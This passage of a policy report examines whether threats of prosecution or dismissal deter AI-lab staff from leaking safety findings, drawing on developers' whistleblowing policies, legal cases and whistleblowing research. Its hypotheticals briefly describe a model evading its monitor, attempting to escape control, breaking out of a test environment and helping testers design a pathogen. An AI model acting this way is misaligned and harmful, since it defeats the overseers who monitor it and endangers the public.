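Such a promise would not bind a prosecutor, but it could make a conviction much harder to obtain. An engineer who had followed a written policy allowing disclosure as a last resort could argue that the company had authorised the disclosure, which would be a good defence to a charge under § 1832 or California's computer crime law.

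Developers have partly met demands to drop non-disparagement terms and provide anonymous reporting lines. OpenAI has done both, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous line. No major developer is known to have agreed not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential safety information to the press after other channels have failed.

### What developers' policies allow

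In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups and former insiders began a campaign for AI developers to publish their reporting policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, runs the campaign. When it began, OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its policy (Whistleblower-Netzwerk, 2025). Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published theirs by January 2026.

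| Developer | What staff may report | To whom | Disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Managers, the compliance team, an anonymous line, and government authorities | Unauthorised media leaks count as misconduct; an appendix sets out the limited rights of staff in the EU |
| Anthropic | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other misconduct | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer | AIWI's account of the policy mentions no such right |
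| Google DeepMind | No whistleblowing policy published | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | No whistleblowing policy published | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | Has an unpublished policy | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has the broadest of these rules. Staff may go to Congress, a regulator or California's attorney general without telling the company first. They can report unsafe model behaviour even if nobody has broken a law. All staff can use the anonymous reporting line, whereas SB 53 protects only "covered employees".

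But the policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, alongside theft and fraud. Employees are asked to report misconduct they notice, so a colleague who knew that the engineer had spoken to a journalist would be expected to report the engineer. The list also includes unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels", which may be how OpenAI viewed the Signal chats. Outside evaluators are not among the authorities to which staff are always free to report.

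OpenAI tells its staff in the EU that the law may protect them if they go to the media under the conditions in the Whistleblower Directive. Its policy includes no equivalent statement for staff in San Francisco.

In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It said that because its technology affects US national security, current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. The distinction is more helpful for a training method than for a finding of danger, which may not be a trade secret.

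AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive any leading developer had published, but found no way for staff to appeal the outcome of a report. AIWI also doubted that the promise not to retaliate was enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing rules cover much less. They apply to breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, so a dangerous finding that breaks none of the framework's commitments may fall outside them. Staff can report anonymously, and some outside research partners seem able to use the channel too, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The company promises to monitor and review how well the system works, which AIWI said no other leading developer had done. Anthropic updated the policy in March 2026.

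Less is known about the others. xAI said in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy covered only its own employees (Future of Life Institute, *Survey Responses*, 2025), so contractors may have to rely on other protections. SB 53 probably requires all three companies to give at least some of their staff an anonymous reporting channel, but it does not require them to publish their wider whistleblowing policies.

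### Which cases developers have taken to the police

The insider cases known to have reached the police involved copied files, leaked software or a hidden device. Google said it referred Linwei Ding to law enforcement for taking its AI documents. Abdulrahman Alfozan was prosecuted after OpenAI's staff found a recording device.

Microsoft's case against Alex Kibkalo, who leaked Windows software to a blogger, is the closest to a press disclosure. Before going to the FBI, Microsoft's investigators read the blogger's messages on its own Hotmail service. Customers were angry, and in 2014 the company promised to stop inspecting their private messages in such cases and to refer the matter to law enforcement if further action was needed. The change was good for privacy but may have made police involvement in leaks more likely.

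None of these three cases was about safety information, and no public case has been found in which a developer asked the police to pursue someone only for giving safety information to a journalist. Some insiders have openly given journalists similar information and, as far as is known, have not been charged. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told *The Washington Post* that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and published conversations with it. Google dismissed him the next month, saying he had violated its employment and data security policies.

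Kokotajlo's case is closer to the hypothetical engineer's act A. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he told *The New York Times* under his own name that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft denied it, then reversed its position, as congressional Democrats Warren and Trahan noted in a letter to Altman. The reversal made Kokotajlo's account of an embarrassing safety failure more credible.

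Developers have not always responded publicly to anonymous disclosures either. In July 2025, insiders gave Business Insider documents about a project in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. By late 2025, xAI had not commented publicly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The documents concerned employees' privacy, not a danger from the model.

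Developers have good reasons not to call the police about a leaked safety finding. A trial would draw attention to the finding and could let the defence question executives about what they knew. The company could not control how prosecutors handled the case. A judge can protect trade secrets during a trial, but not the company's reputation. Firing the suspected employee is faster, and the company seldom has to explain it.

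These cases are a small and biased sample. Criminal charges normally become public when a court unseals them, so a prosecution of a well-known AI researcher would very likely be noticed. But grand jury investigations are secret, and a referral that prosecutors decline usually leaves no public record. Companies can also threaten prosecution in private letters or settle disputes confidentially. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that prosecutions of press sources at AI developers are rare, but poor evidence of how often developers have threatened or requested them.

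Even dismissals often become public only because someone tells a reporter. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full answer would show whether the known dismissals are unusual at that company.

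## Evidence on whether legal threats reduce safety disclosures

Nobody can count the safety disclosures that never happened, because an engineer who decides to keep quiet usually leaves no record of the decision. The claim that legal threats suppress disclosures is easier to test in parts. It makes three assumptions:

1. Insiders believe that giving safety information to the press could get them into legal trouble.
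2. That belief makes some of them stay silent or say less.
3. The disclosures lost in this way include some that would have been valuable to the public.

Researchers have fairly good evidence that fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, sometimes about important matters. There is much less evidence about fear of prosecution, and apparently none about AI staff considering talking to a reporter.

### What AI staff believe about the risk

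No published survey seems to measure how many people at AI developers fear prosecution, or even a lawsuit. AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey that may eventually help. It asks staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI about the concerns they could raise, the channels open to them and the barriers to speaking up. It was still collecting answers in June 2026, and no results appear to have been published since.

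People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, though the most frightened may not trust any survey. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the organisers plan to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer easily. A "barrier" could be fear of prison, fear of dismissal or a belief that nobody would listen, but only fear of prison would support the claim about prosecution.

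An earlier article, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading developers about the safety of their work. This suggests that workers have things to disclose, but it doesn't show what stops them from doing so.

A collection of cases from AI and other technology companies offers a better hint. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six people gave their names, and in the other 16 cases insiders spoke anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Sources who hide their names presumably expect some kind of trouble, although people also ask for anonymity because they dislike publicity.

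The named insiders mostly had trouble with their employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked OpenAI equity worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still unemployed when the collection appeared. AIWI mentions no criminal charge against any of the six. OpenAI staff also reportedly feared for their jobs after the dismissals of October 2026.

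One of the anonymous cases may have made insiders more afraid of being caught. In February 2026 sources revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with internal communications and identify who could have seen the leaked information. An engineer who read about this might reasonably expect OpenAI to identify them if they spoke to the press, whatever they thought the penalty would be.

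In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught seems to deter people more than the length of the sentence. If this also holds for leaks, a developer's ability to trace a source may deter staff more than the 10-year maximum sentence for trade secret theft. But being traced most often leads to dismissal, so we would still learn little about the effect of prosecution alone.

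### What journalists report about their sources

Reporters who cover national security have the most experience with sources who fear prosecution. The Obama administration began charging leakers far more often than its predecessors had. In 2013 Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of *The Washington Post*, interviewed 30 experienced Washington journalists for the Committee to Protect Journalists. He concluded that officials had become increasingly afraid to talk to the press.

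Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union reached a similar conclusion in *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), for which they interviewed 46 journalists as well as lawyers and officials. Many of the journalists said sources had become less willing to talk, even about unclassified matters. This finding is the most relevant to AI safety sources because it suggests that prosecutions for leaking classified information can also frighten people who have only unclassified information to disclose.

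Still, the interviews are weak evidence of how large the effect is. The organisations behind them campaign for press freedom, and the journalists were describing other people's fears from memory. Edward Snowden had also just revealed the extent of American surveillance, and agencies had begun programmes to detect disloyal staff. The journalists blamed these developments along with the prosecutions, so the interviews cannot isolate the effect of prosecutions.

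A survey from the same period suggests a less dramatic effect. In late 2014, the Pew Research Center questioned 671 members of a professional association for investigative journalists. Only 14% said that in the past year, worries about surveillance or hacking had kept them from pursuing a story or contacting a source, or had made them consider leaving investigative journalism. But while reporters can notice when a source stops talking to them, they can't notice when someone decides never to contact them.

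The journalists' experience applies more to the government evaluator than to the engineer. An evaluator at CAISI may have colleagues with security clearances and know of officials who have gone to prison. An engineer at a developer is less likely to know of anyone who has.

### The threat of dismissal in a laboratory experiment

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe wrongdoing that nobody reports. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) put 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, into groups of four. The employer in each group could earn extra money by breaking a fictitious law, at the expense of a third party who could do nothing about it. An employee saw the employer's choice and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor then decided whether to pay for an investigation, and the employer decided whether to dismiss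 the employee. Each session had 30 rounds, with new groups in every round.

Half the employees were less productive than the worker who would replace them, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they made a report. In some sessions, employees had no protection. In others, employees who made a report could not be dismissed, even if the report was false. In a third group of sessions, they were protected only if an investigation confirmed the report.

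| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only for confirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees who reported wrongdoing that had not happened | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees who reported wrongdoing that had not happened | 14% | 38% | 5% |
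| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protection raised true reports by 21 to 25 percentage points. That probably understates how much the threat of dismissal matters, because the less productive employees almost always lost their jobs whether or not they reported. In another version, the replacement worker was no better than these employees, so they usually kept their jobs if they stayed silent. Employers dismissed 77% of those who reported and 18% of those who did not. These employees reported wrongdoing 48% of the time without protection and 95% of the time with it.

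The threat of dismissal roughly halved disclosures when staying silent was a good way to keep the job. This is strong evidence that retaliation changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be at an AI developer. The participants earned 21 euros on average, had not promised anyone secrecy, and reported to an official rather than to the public. An engineer has more to lose, but may also care much more about the danger.

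The rise in false reports is the main evidence against generous protection. Employees who expected to be dismissed made false reports to save their jobs, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate any report. As a result, 38% of wrongdoing went undetected with protection, compared with 29% without it, and protection did not significantly reduce how often employers broke the law. In the version with lower-quality replacements, protection deterred some employers but again produced many more false reports.

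When protection covered only confirmed reports, reports were more reliable than they had been without protection, but prosecutors investigated fewer of them. False reports therefore do not fully explain why prosecutors investigated less. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports from people they know to be protected.

The employees in this experiment lost nothing by making a false report. The researchers expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where an accusation can ruin friendships and future job prospects. A press source's incentive would also be different, because protection from prosecution does not save anyone's job and so gives a poor performer no reason to invent a dangerous finding. A rule that stopped a developer from dismissing anyone who spoke to a reporter might give them a reason. Reporters also check stories before publishing them, though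 they would find it hard to check a claim about an unreleased model.

### What happens when losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied the same fear outside the laboratory, using large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly for employees without making workplaces more dangerous. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls.

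The size of the effect is less certain. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, which seems to be an earlier version of the research, estimated in its abstract that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely eliminated job losses for whistleblowers. The abstract estimated the effect of this hypothetical law from changes in benefits, and the later abstract omits the figure. The figure is better treated as a rough indication that fear of dismissal suppresses a substantial share of complaints.

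Unemployment benefits would matter little to highly paid AI engineers. For many of them, unvested shares or a work visa would be a better measure of what they would lose if dismissed. They may also find new jobs more easily than factory workers, unless other developers regard them as leakers. The study supports the general point that people disclose more when they have less to lose by it, and prosecution would add penalties that no benefit can offset, such as prison and a criminal record.

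### Money and public opinion

A source also cares what other people will think. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested this with 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They assigned some participants to small firms, whose members solved puzzles together to build loyalty. A manager could then break the law to double the firm's shared earnings, which benefited the employees but took money from members of the public. Employees said in advance whether they would report this. Reporting cost them money and led to a fine for the manager, but did not repay the public.

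In sessions without a reward, between 9% and 23% of employees were willing to pay to report their manager. A reward that more than covered the cost of reporting increased whistleblowing by 36 percentage points when the public did not know it was losing money, and by 21 points when the public knew.

In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. This option reduced whistleblowing by about 16 points when the public did not know about the harm and increased it by about as much when the public knew. Employees apparently expected people who knew they had been harmed to see them as heroes, and people who did not know to see them as snitches.

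The increase varied across conditions. The chance of approval raised whistleblowing from 21% to 57% when the public knew about the harm and there was a reward, but made no clear difference without a reward. Each combination of conditions included only 20 to 34 employees, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Butler and colleagues' results suggest another way a criminal charge could discourage disclosures, by making a source look like a thief or traitor instead of someone who warned the public. They did not study prosecution, though, and press sources rarely receive a reward. A newspaper story could have the opposite effect from a charge because it tells readers about a danger they did not know they faced, which reports in the experiment never did. But many AI dangers are risks of future harm, which readers may find harder to appreciate than money already lost.

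### Fear of deportation and workplace safety complaints

The best field evidence on how a government threat affects safety reporting comes from immigration enforcement. In July 2005, immigration agents in Goldsboro, North Carolina, posed as officials from OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator. They told mostly Hispanic construction workers to attend a compulsory safety meeting, then arrested the undocumented workers who came. Afterwards, complaints to OSHA fell sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but hardly changed at others.

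Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied a much larger programme, Secure Communities. Between 2008 and 2013 it required local police to send immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested, which greatly increased the risk of deportation. Counties joined at different times, so the researchers could compare inspections that followed a complaint before and after each county joined, in industries with many Hispanic workers and industries with few.

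They estimated that the programme reduced complaints by at least 18% in an industry whose local workforce was entirely Hispanic, compared with one that had no Hispanic workers. Complaints fell in the first year and kept falling. OSHA had no part in deporting anyone, and some of the workers who stopped complaining may have been citizens worried about relatives. A government threat can evidently reduce complaints even when complaining is legal and the threat is aimed at something else.

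An AI engineer's situation differs from that of these workers, who were complaining to a regulator about their own working conditions and knew that deportation was a real possibility because it was happening around them. Prosecutions of AI insiders over press disclosures are so rare that their effect could be far smaller. But complaints in North Carolina fell after a single well-publicized raid. One prominent prosecution of a safety researcher might likewise frighten people far more than the actual risk warrants, though nobody can know this in advance.

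The effect disappeared in unionized workplaces. Grittner and Johnson think this is because unions let workers complain anonymously. A journalist can also keep a source's identity from the authorities, but less reliably, because prosecutors can seek the journalist's phone records and testimony.

### Air traffic controllers in the Netherlands and Denmark

In the aviation evidence, the legal threat is prosecution. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines plane abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another plane was being towed across the runway in poor visibility. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The first court fined two and acquitted the third. In 2002, an appeal court convicted all three but imposed no punishment.

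Safety reports at LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, then "tumbled", according to an account on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. Writers on aviation safety often say that reports fell by about half. That figure seems to come from a 2002 article by Bert Ruitenberg in the magazine of the international controllers' federation, which opposed such prosecutions. There appears to be no published series of counts that would let outsiders check the fall or see how long it lasted. *Just Culture Application in the Netherlands’ Aviation domain and LVNL* describes the case as one of the few reported at an air traffic control provider, so there is little to compare it with.

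Even so, reports fell although the courts ultimately imposed no penalty. Being investigated and tried for years may be enough to discourage reporting. Dutch prosecutors later restricted such cases mainly to accidents, serious incidents and persistent violations caused by intent or gross negligence. Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, has said that staff gradually became willing to be open about errors, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024).

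Denmark changed its law before a similar case could arise. Danish air traffic controllers had reported very few incidents, partly because they could be punished for them and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and gave controllers immunity if they reported within 72 hours, unless the incident was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote in 2003 that the company had received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before.

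Such a large increase is hard to attribute entirely to chance, but it does not measure the effect of immunity alone. The law also required controllers to report, and the new system collected minor events that nobody would previously have written down. Naviair also wanted the reform it was promoting to succeed. The number of serious incidents reported would be a better measure than the total.

Both countries' figures concern people who report their own mistakes. In *Just Culture*, Brüggen describes a Swiss controller who was convicted after missing an error in a radio exchange, although automatic warnings kept the two planes apart. A controller who reports such an error may be handing evidence to a prosecutor. The engineer in the hypothetical case reports a failure by the company's model, and could be prosecuted for disclosing the failure but not for causing it. The comparison is closer for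 an engineer who built the monitoring software that failed.

The Danish reform is even less like a press disclosure, because the law kept reports from journalists and punished people who broke the reports' confidentiality. Controllers reported more when they could expect neither punishment nor publicity, but the Danish figures do not separate the effects of the two protections. The increase could therefore be cited both by a developer arguing that leaks make staff less candid and by a whistleblower's lawyer arguing that the fear of punishment does.

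### Which disclosures go missing

The field studies suggest that threats discourage useful complaints as well as false or trivial ones, whose loss would do little harm. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos report that when higher unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints, regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties. Violations should not have risen if the additional complaints had been worthless.

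The deportation study gives the clearest sign of harm. As complaints fell, injuries rose by at least 16% in all-Hispanic workforces compared with workforces that had no Hispanic workers. Violations of safety rules rose too. Grittner and Johnson concluded in a later version of the research, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), that employers were probably spending less effort on safety because they knew workers were less likely to complain. An AI developer whose staff never talk to outsiders might also be tempted to spend less effort on safety, although it does not face routine safety inspections that a complaint could trigger.

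The disclosures that disappear first may still be weaker than those that remain. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) found that the "selectivity" of sexual harassment charges rose by more than 30% after North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half, which means that the people who still came forward tended to have stronger or more serious cases. Those who stayed silent may have suffered real harassment that was less severe or harder to prove.

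That pattern would be a particular problem for AI safety because early evidence of a danger is often ambiguous. An engineer who is certain that a model is about to cause a disaster may risk prison to disclose it, but one who has seen a model evade its monitor twice, and can't tell whether it will happen again, has more reason to keep quiet. The second engineer's warning might still come early enough for someone to act on it.

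Research on rewards, the opposite of threats, provides another check. The US False Claims Act lets people sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined the effects of appeals-court decisions that made such suits more rewarding. More people sued, and the government joined a larger percentage of the lawsuits, so higher rewards did not simply attract bad cases. On the quality of cases, this field evidence is more encouraging than the Hamburg experiment, perhaps because bringing a lawsuit takes far more effort than pressing a button.

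For AI, the cases that reached the press give some idea of what a stronger threat could suppress. In April 2025, for example, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of models than those it released. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves. AIWI's collection of cases relies on public sources, and AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the details. The collection also omits everyone who stayed silent, so it cannot show whether their information was as valuable.

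No study measures the harmful leaks that legal threats prevent. Some insiders might otherwise disclose training methods, users' private conversations or instructions for misusing a model. If insiders understood the law well, legal threats would deter these disclosures most. The engineer would see that handing over a training method (act C) is much riskier than describing a failed safety test from memory (act A). But an engineer who knows only that the confidentiality agreement covers everything, and that people sometimes go to prison for leaking, may be equally afraid of both. A survey could fairly easily find out whether AI staff know the difference in risk.

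## Arguments for and against prosecuting safety leaks

Prosecuting an engineer who gave a reporter a test result is harder to justify than prosecuting one who sold a training method to a competitor. One argument for it is that the threat of prosecution makes everyone safer, rather than that it protects the developer's profits. On this view, safety work depends on people writing down bad news and showing it to others, and they may do less of this if any document could end up in a newspaper. Some of these documents are also dangerous in themselves, and the person who leaks one is badly placed to judge the consequences and could have gone to an official instead.

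### Whether confidentiality makes developers share more

When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, its research leaders wrote in a statement printed by the Financial Express that the work required "a high degree of trust". A company with something to hide might write the same, so evidence from government is more useful. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) quotes a White House official as saying that after heavy leaking on an issue, senior staff cut the number of people who could see the information. A developer that reacted in the same way might keep a monitor's failed test from the engineers who could fix it.

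This is evidence that leaks reduce sharing, but not that prosecutions restore it. People who fear punishment also share less. No prosecutor is known to have been involved in the OpenAI dismissals, but the blogger thezvi still predicted afterward, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that trust would fall and people would speak less freely, whatever the facts turned out to be. Prosecutions would have to prevent enough leaks to make up for the frank conversations they discouraged, and nobody has measured either effect.

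Dismissal and civil suits already deter most employees. The threat of prosecution adds the most deterrence for people the developer can't otherwise hurt much, such as those who have resigned or are too rich to worry about damages. This gap matters because some staff in the industry own millions of dollars in shares. But a criminal threat deters cautious people more than reckless ones. Pozen similarly argues that a small risk of punishment already discourages most junior officials, and that many of the rest may be too reckless for more prosecutions to make much difference.

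### Dangerous details and bad judgment

The argument for prosecution is most convincing when a document contains details that someone could misuse. A report on whether a model will assist with biological weapons may include the prompts that got the model to help. Publication is also hard to undo. Rowe (2007) imagines a software company whose source code appears on the internet, and a court that refuses to stop a competitor from using the code because it is no longer secret. A court could do even less about a published method for making a pathogen.

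Some members of Congress are also worried about insiders. In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent theft of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). But these concerns apply to the details of a safety test rather than its finding. An attacker who learns only that a model helped testers plan an attack knows, at most, that the model is worth trying.

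A source may also misjudge the finding itself, for example because they don't know that a colleague fixed the flaw last week. Mistaken leaks become more likely as more people have the information, because whoever most overestimates the benefit of leaking in effect decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If 100 engineers know something that should stay secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to leak it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63%.

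The same arithmetic helps when the information should come out, because only one of the 100 insiders has to be brave enough to disclose it. A threat of prosecution strong enough to silence all of them removes that safeguard. The developer has a conflict of interest in judging what should come out, since it loses sales when people learn of a danger. And when a source goes to a good reporter, the reporter and editors can check the claim and leave out harmful details, so the source does not decide alone.

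### Whether official channels are enough

If an insider can warn someone with the power to act, a newspaper story may do harm for no extra benefit. The US trade secret immunity for disclosures to officials and lawyers reflects this idea. An early draft of *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposed the immunity, and Congress drew on that draft in 2016. Menell wanted to let whistleblowers give evidence to "trusted intermediaries" who were themselves bound to keep it confidential.

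The first reported case on the Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity involved Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum. He took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer, saying they might be evidence of misconduct, and Unum sued him. In December 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secret claims because Loftus had not yet shown that the immunity applied. The judge also ordered him and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court and destroy their copies. Menell's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) criticised the ruling, arguing that Congress had meant to spare people like Loftus the cost of a lawsuit.

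The immunity would not protect an engineer who found a danger that broke no law, even if a judge applied it generously. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as one did in the Hugging Face incident, and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The official who received the warning might also be unable to act, since CAISI does not license models. The argument that insiders should use official channels is therefore strong when they have evidence of fraud, but much weaker when the danger is legal.

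### The press as a last resort

Opponents of prosecution argue that only insiders know about some dangers and that officials sometimes cannot or will not act on them. Publicity sometimes forces officials to act, and in those cases punishing the source would remove the only remedy left.

Past leaks offer some support. Pozen notes that several famous sources went to the press only after Congress disappointed them. Daniel Ellsberg approached two senators before giving *The New York Times* the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Within six months of the first stories based on Edward Snowden's documents, members of Congress introduced 19 bills to reform the National Security Agency's surveillance (Benkler, 2014, *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers*). But introducing a bill is easy, and people are more likely to remember leaks that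 led to change. Congress can also change a government agency's conduct more easily than a private company's.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disclosure is a last resort. The source decides when the other options have run out, and a manager who rejects a warning may have good reasons. The argument also justifies disclosing only what people need to understand the danger, so it supports describing the failed test (act A) or handing over the memo of results (act B) more than revealing the training method (act C).

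Disclosure laws could offer an alternative to press leaks. The legal scholar Kapczynski argues that governments can require companies to disclose secrets about a product's nature, including data on its risks, as a condition of selling it. An engineer would have less reason to leak a test result that the developer already had to publish.

### Why governments prosecute few leaks

Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, tried to explain why the US government constantly denounced leaks but prosecuted so few. In the 96 years from the Espionage Act to 2013, it brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the media. Pozen thought the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to find and trials risk exposing more secrets, was only part of the answer. Between 2005 and 2009, the FBI opened 26 leak investigations and identified suspects in 14 of them. Agencies referred only about 40 leaks a year to the Justice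 Department, although several studies suggested that leaks of classified information happened almost daily. In 2000, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have criminalized disclosing any classified information, partly because it might discourage officials from legitimate public discussion.

Pozen argues that leaders tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Presidents like to give journalists information anonymously. If prosecutors stopped everyone else from leaking, readers would assume that every anonymous story came from the White House and would trust such stories less. Leaks also satisfy members of Congress and journalists who might otherwise demand a less secretive government. Leaders limit leaking mostly through informal punishments, such as excluding suspects from meetings or moving them to obscure jobs. Senior officials have a lot of freedom to talk, while junior staff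 face a greater risk of formal punishment.

Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that legal, technological and political constraints explain the government's restraint better than deliberate choice does. If he is right, prosecutions should become more common as computer logs and AI tools make sources easier to trace, whereas Pozen's account implies that leaders will often hold back even when they know who the source is. One piece of Pozen's evidence has since become weaker. He found no sign that any president or attorney general had considered loosening the limits on subpoenas to journalists, but Attorney General Pam Bondi loosened them in 2025, although the limits she loosened were stricter than those he had studied.

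### Whether Pozen's theory applies to companies

Some of Pozen's account fits AI developers well. They can punish suspected sources informally more easily than an agency can. They also control much of what prosecutors hear about, since outsiders rarely know that a company has lost a secret. Executives talk to reporters too, so a trial could raise awkward questions about why only the engineer was charged.

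AI developers have much less reason than a president to want leaks. A president needs anonymous stories partly because so much government information is classified, whereas a developer can immediately publish almost anything about its own models. Leaks also harm a company more, because competitors can use the information. Developers have probably refrained from seeking prosecutions so far more to avoid the bad publicity of a trial than because leaks benefit them. That could therefore change if a leak were valuable enough, or if a prosecutor did not mind embarrassing the company.

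Pozen's point about Congress does apply to AI leaks. House Democrats relied on a *New York Times* story when they wrote to OpenAI about its staff's warnings. Leaks like this let lawmakers monitor the industry with little effort, which may make them slower to require developers to disclose such information.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the developer falsely announces that its monitor has caught every attempt by the model to escape its control. The engineer gives a reporter a memo recording two attempts that the monitor missed.

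The safety argument for prosecution is weak here. Keeping the memo secret protects a falsehood, and readers can judge the memo's value by comparing it with the announcement. The last-resort argument is also imperfect, because California's attorney general can seek penalties for some false claims about catastrophic risk. But a penalty case could take years, and customers who relied on the announcement need the correction now. The engineer should have checked that the memo was still accurate. If later tests had shown that the two misses were recording errors, the disclosure would have been careless, but dismissal would seem punishment enough.

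Suppose instead that the developer is about to release a model that helped testers design a pathogen. The engineer gives the reporter the full test report, including the prompts and the model's answers, which could show others how to misuse the model.

The public has a strong interest in knowing that the model failed the test, but almost none in seeing the prompts. The engineer might argue that nobody would believe the story without the prompts, but an expert evaluator could check them, and a reporter's laptop is a poor place to store them. A criminal penalty is easier to defend here than in the other two cases, even if the engineer meant well.

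Yet current US law is poorly suited to prosecuting this leak. Trade secret theft depends on an intended economic benefit, not on how dangerous the information is. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), forbids distributing information about making weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends it to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient does. An engineer trying to stop a release wants to prevent such violence. Congress could create a narrow offence of recklessly disclosing such instructions, which would leave the engineer free to reveal that the test had failed.

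In the last case, the engineer tells a manager that the model can evade its monitor and gets no reply for three months. The developer then releases the model, and the engineer goes to a reporter.

A manager who is said to have ignored a warning may have considered it and disagreed. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also normally requires a source to try an outside authority before going to the press, and an engineer who has told only a manager has not done that. In the United States, however, the engineer may not find an authority with power over a danger that breaks no law.

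Prosecuting an engineer who reported a safety flaw to a manager before going to the press would discourage internal reporting. The person who reported the flaw will be an obvious suspect when the story appears, so colleagues will learn that it is safer to go to the press without telling a manager first. Anyone who wants staff to report problems internally should therefore be reluctant to see the engineer charged, at least if the disclosure contained no hazardous detail.

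### Reforms that people have proposed

| Reform | Who supports it | Charges it would affect | Would it cover a disclosure to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest defence | Representative Rashida Tlaib and six other House members | Those under two sections of the Espionage Act | Yes |
| Wider trade secret immunity | Some legal scholars favour rebalancing the law, but no bill to add journalists has been found | Trade secret charges, and civil suits | Only if Congress added journalists |
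| Limits on charging decisions | The Justice Department has adopted some; no proposal specific to AI has been found | Whichever federal charges the policy named | It could |
| Stronger official channels | Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues, and Anthropic | None directly | No |

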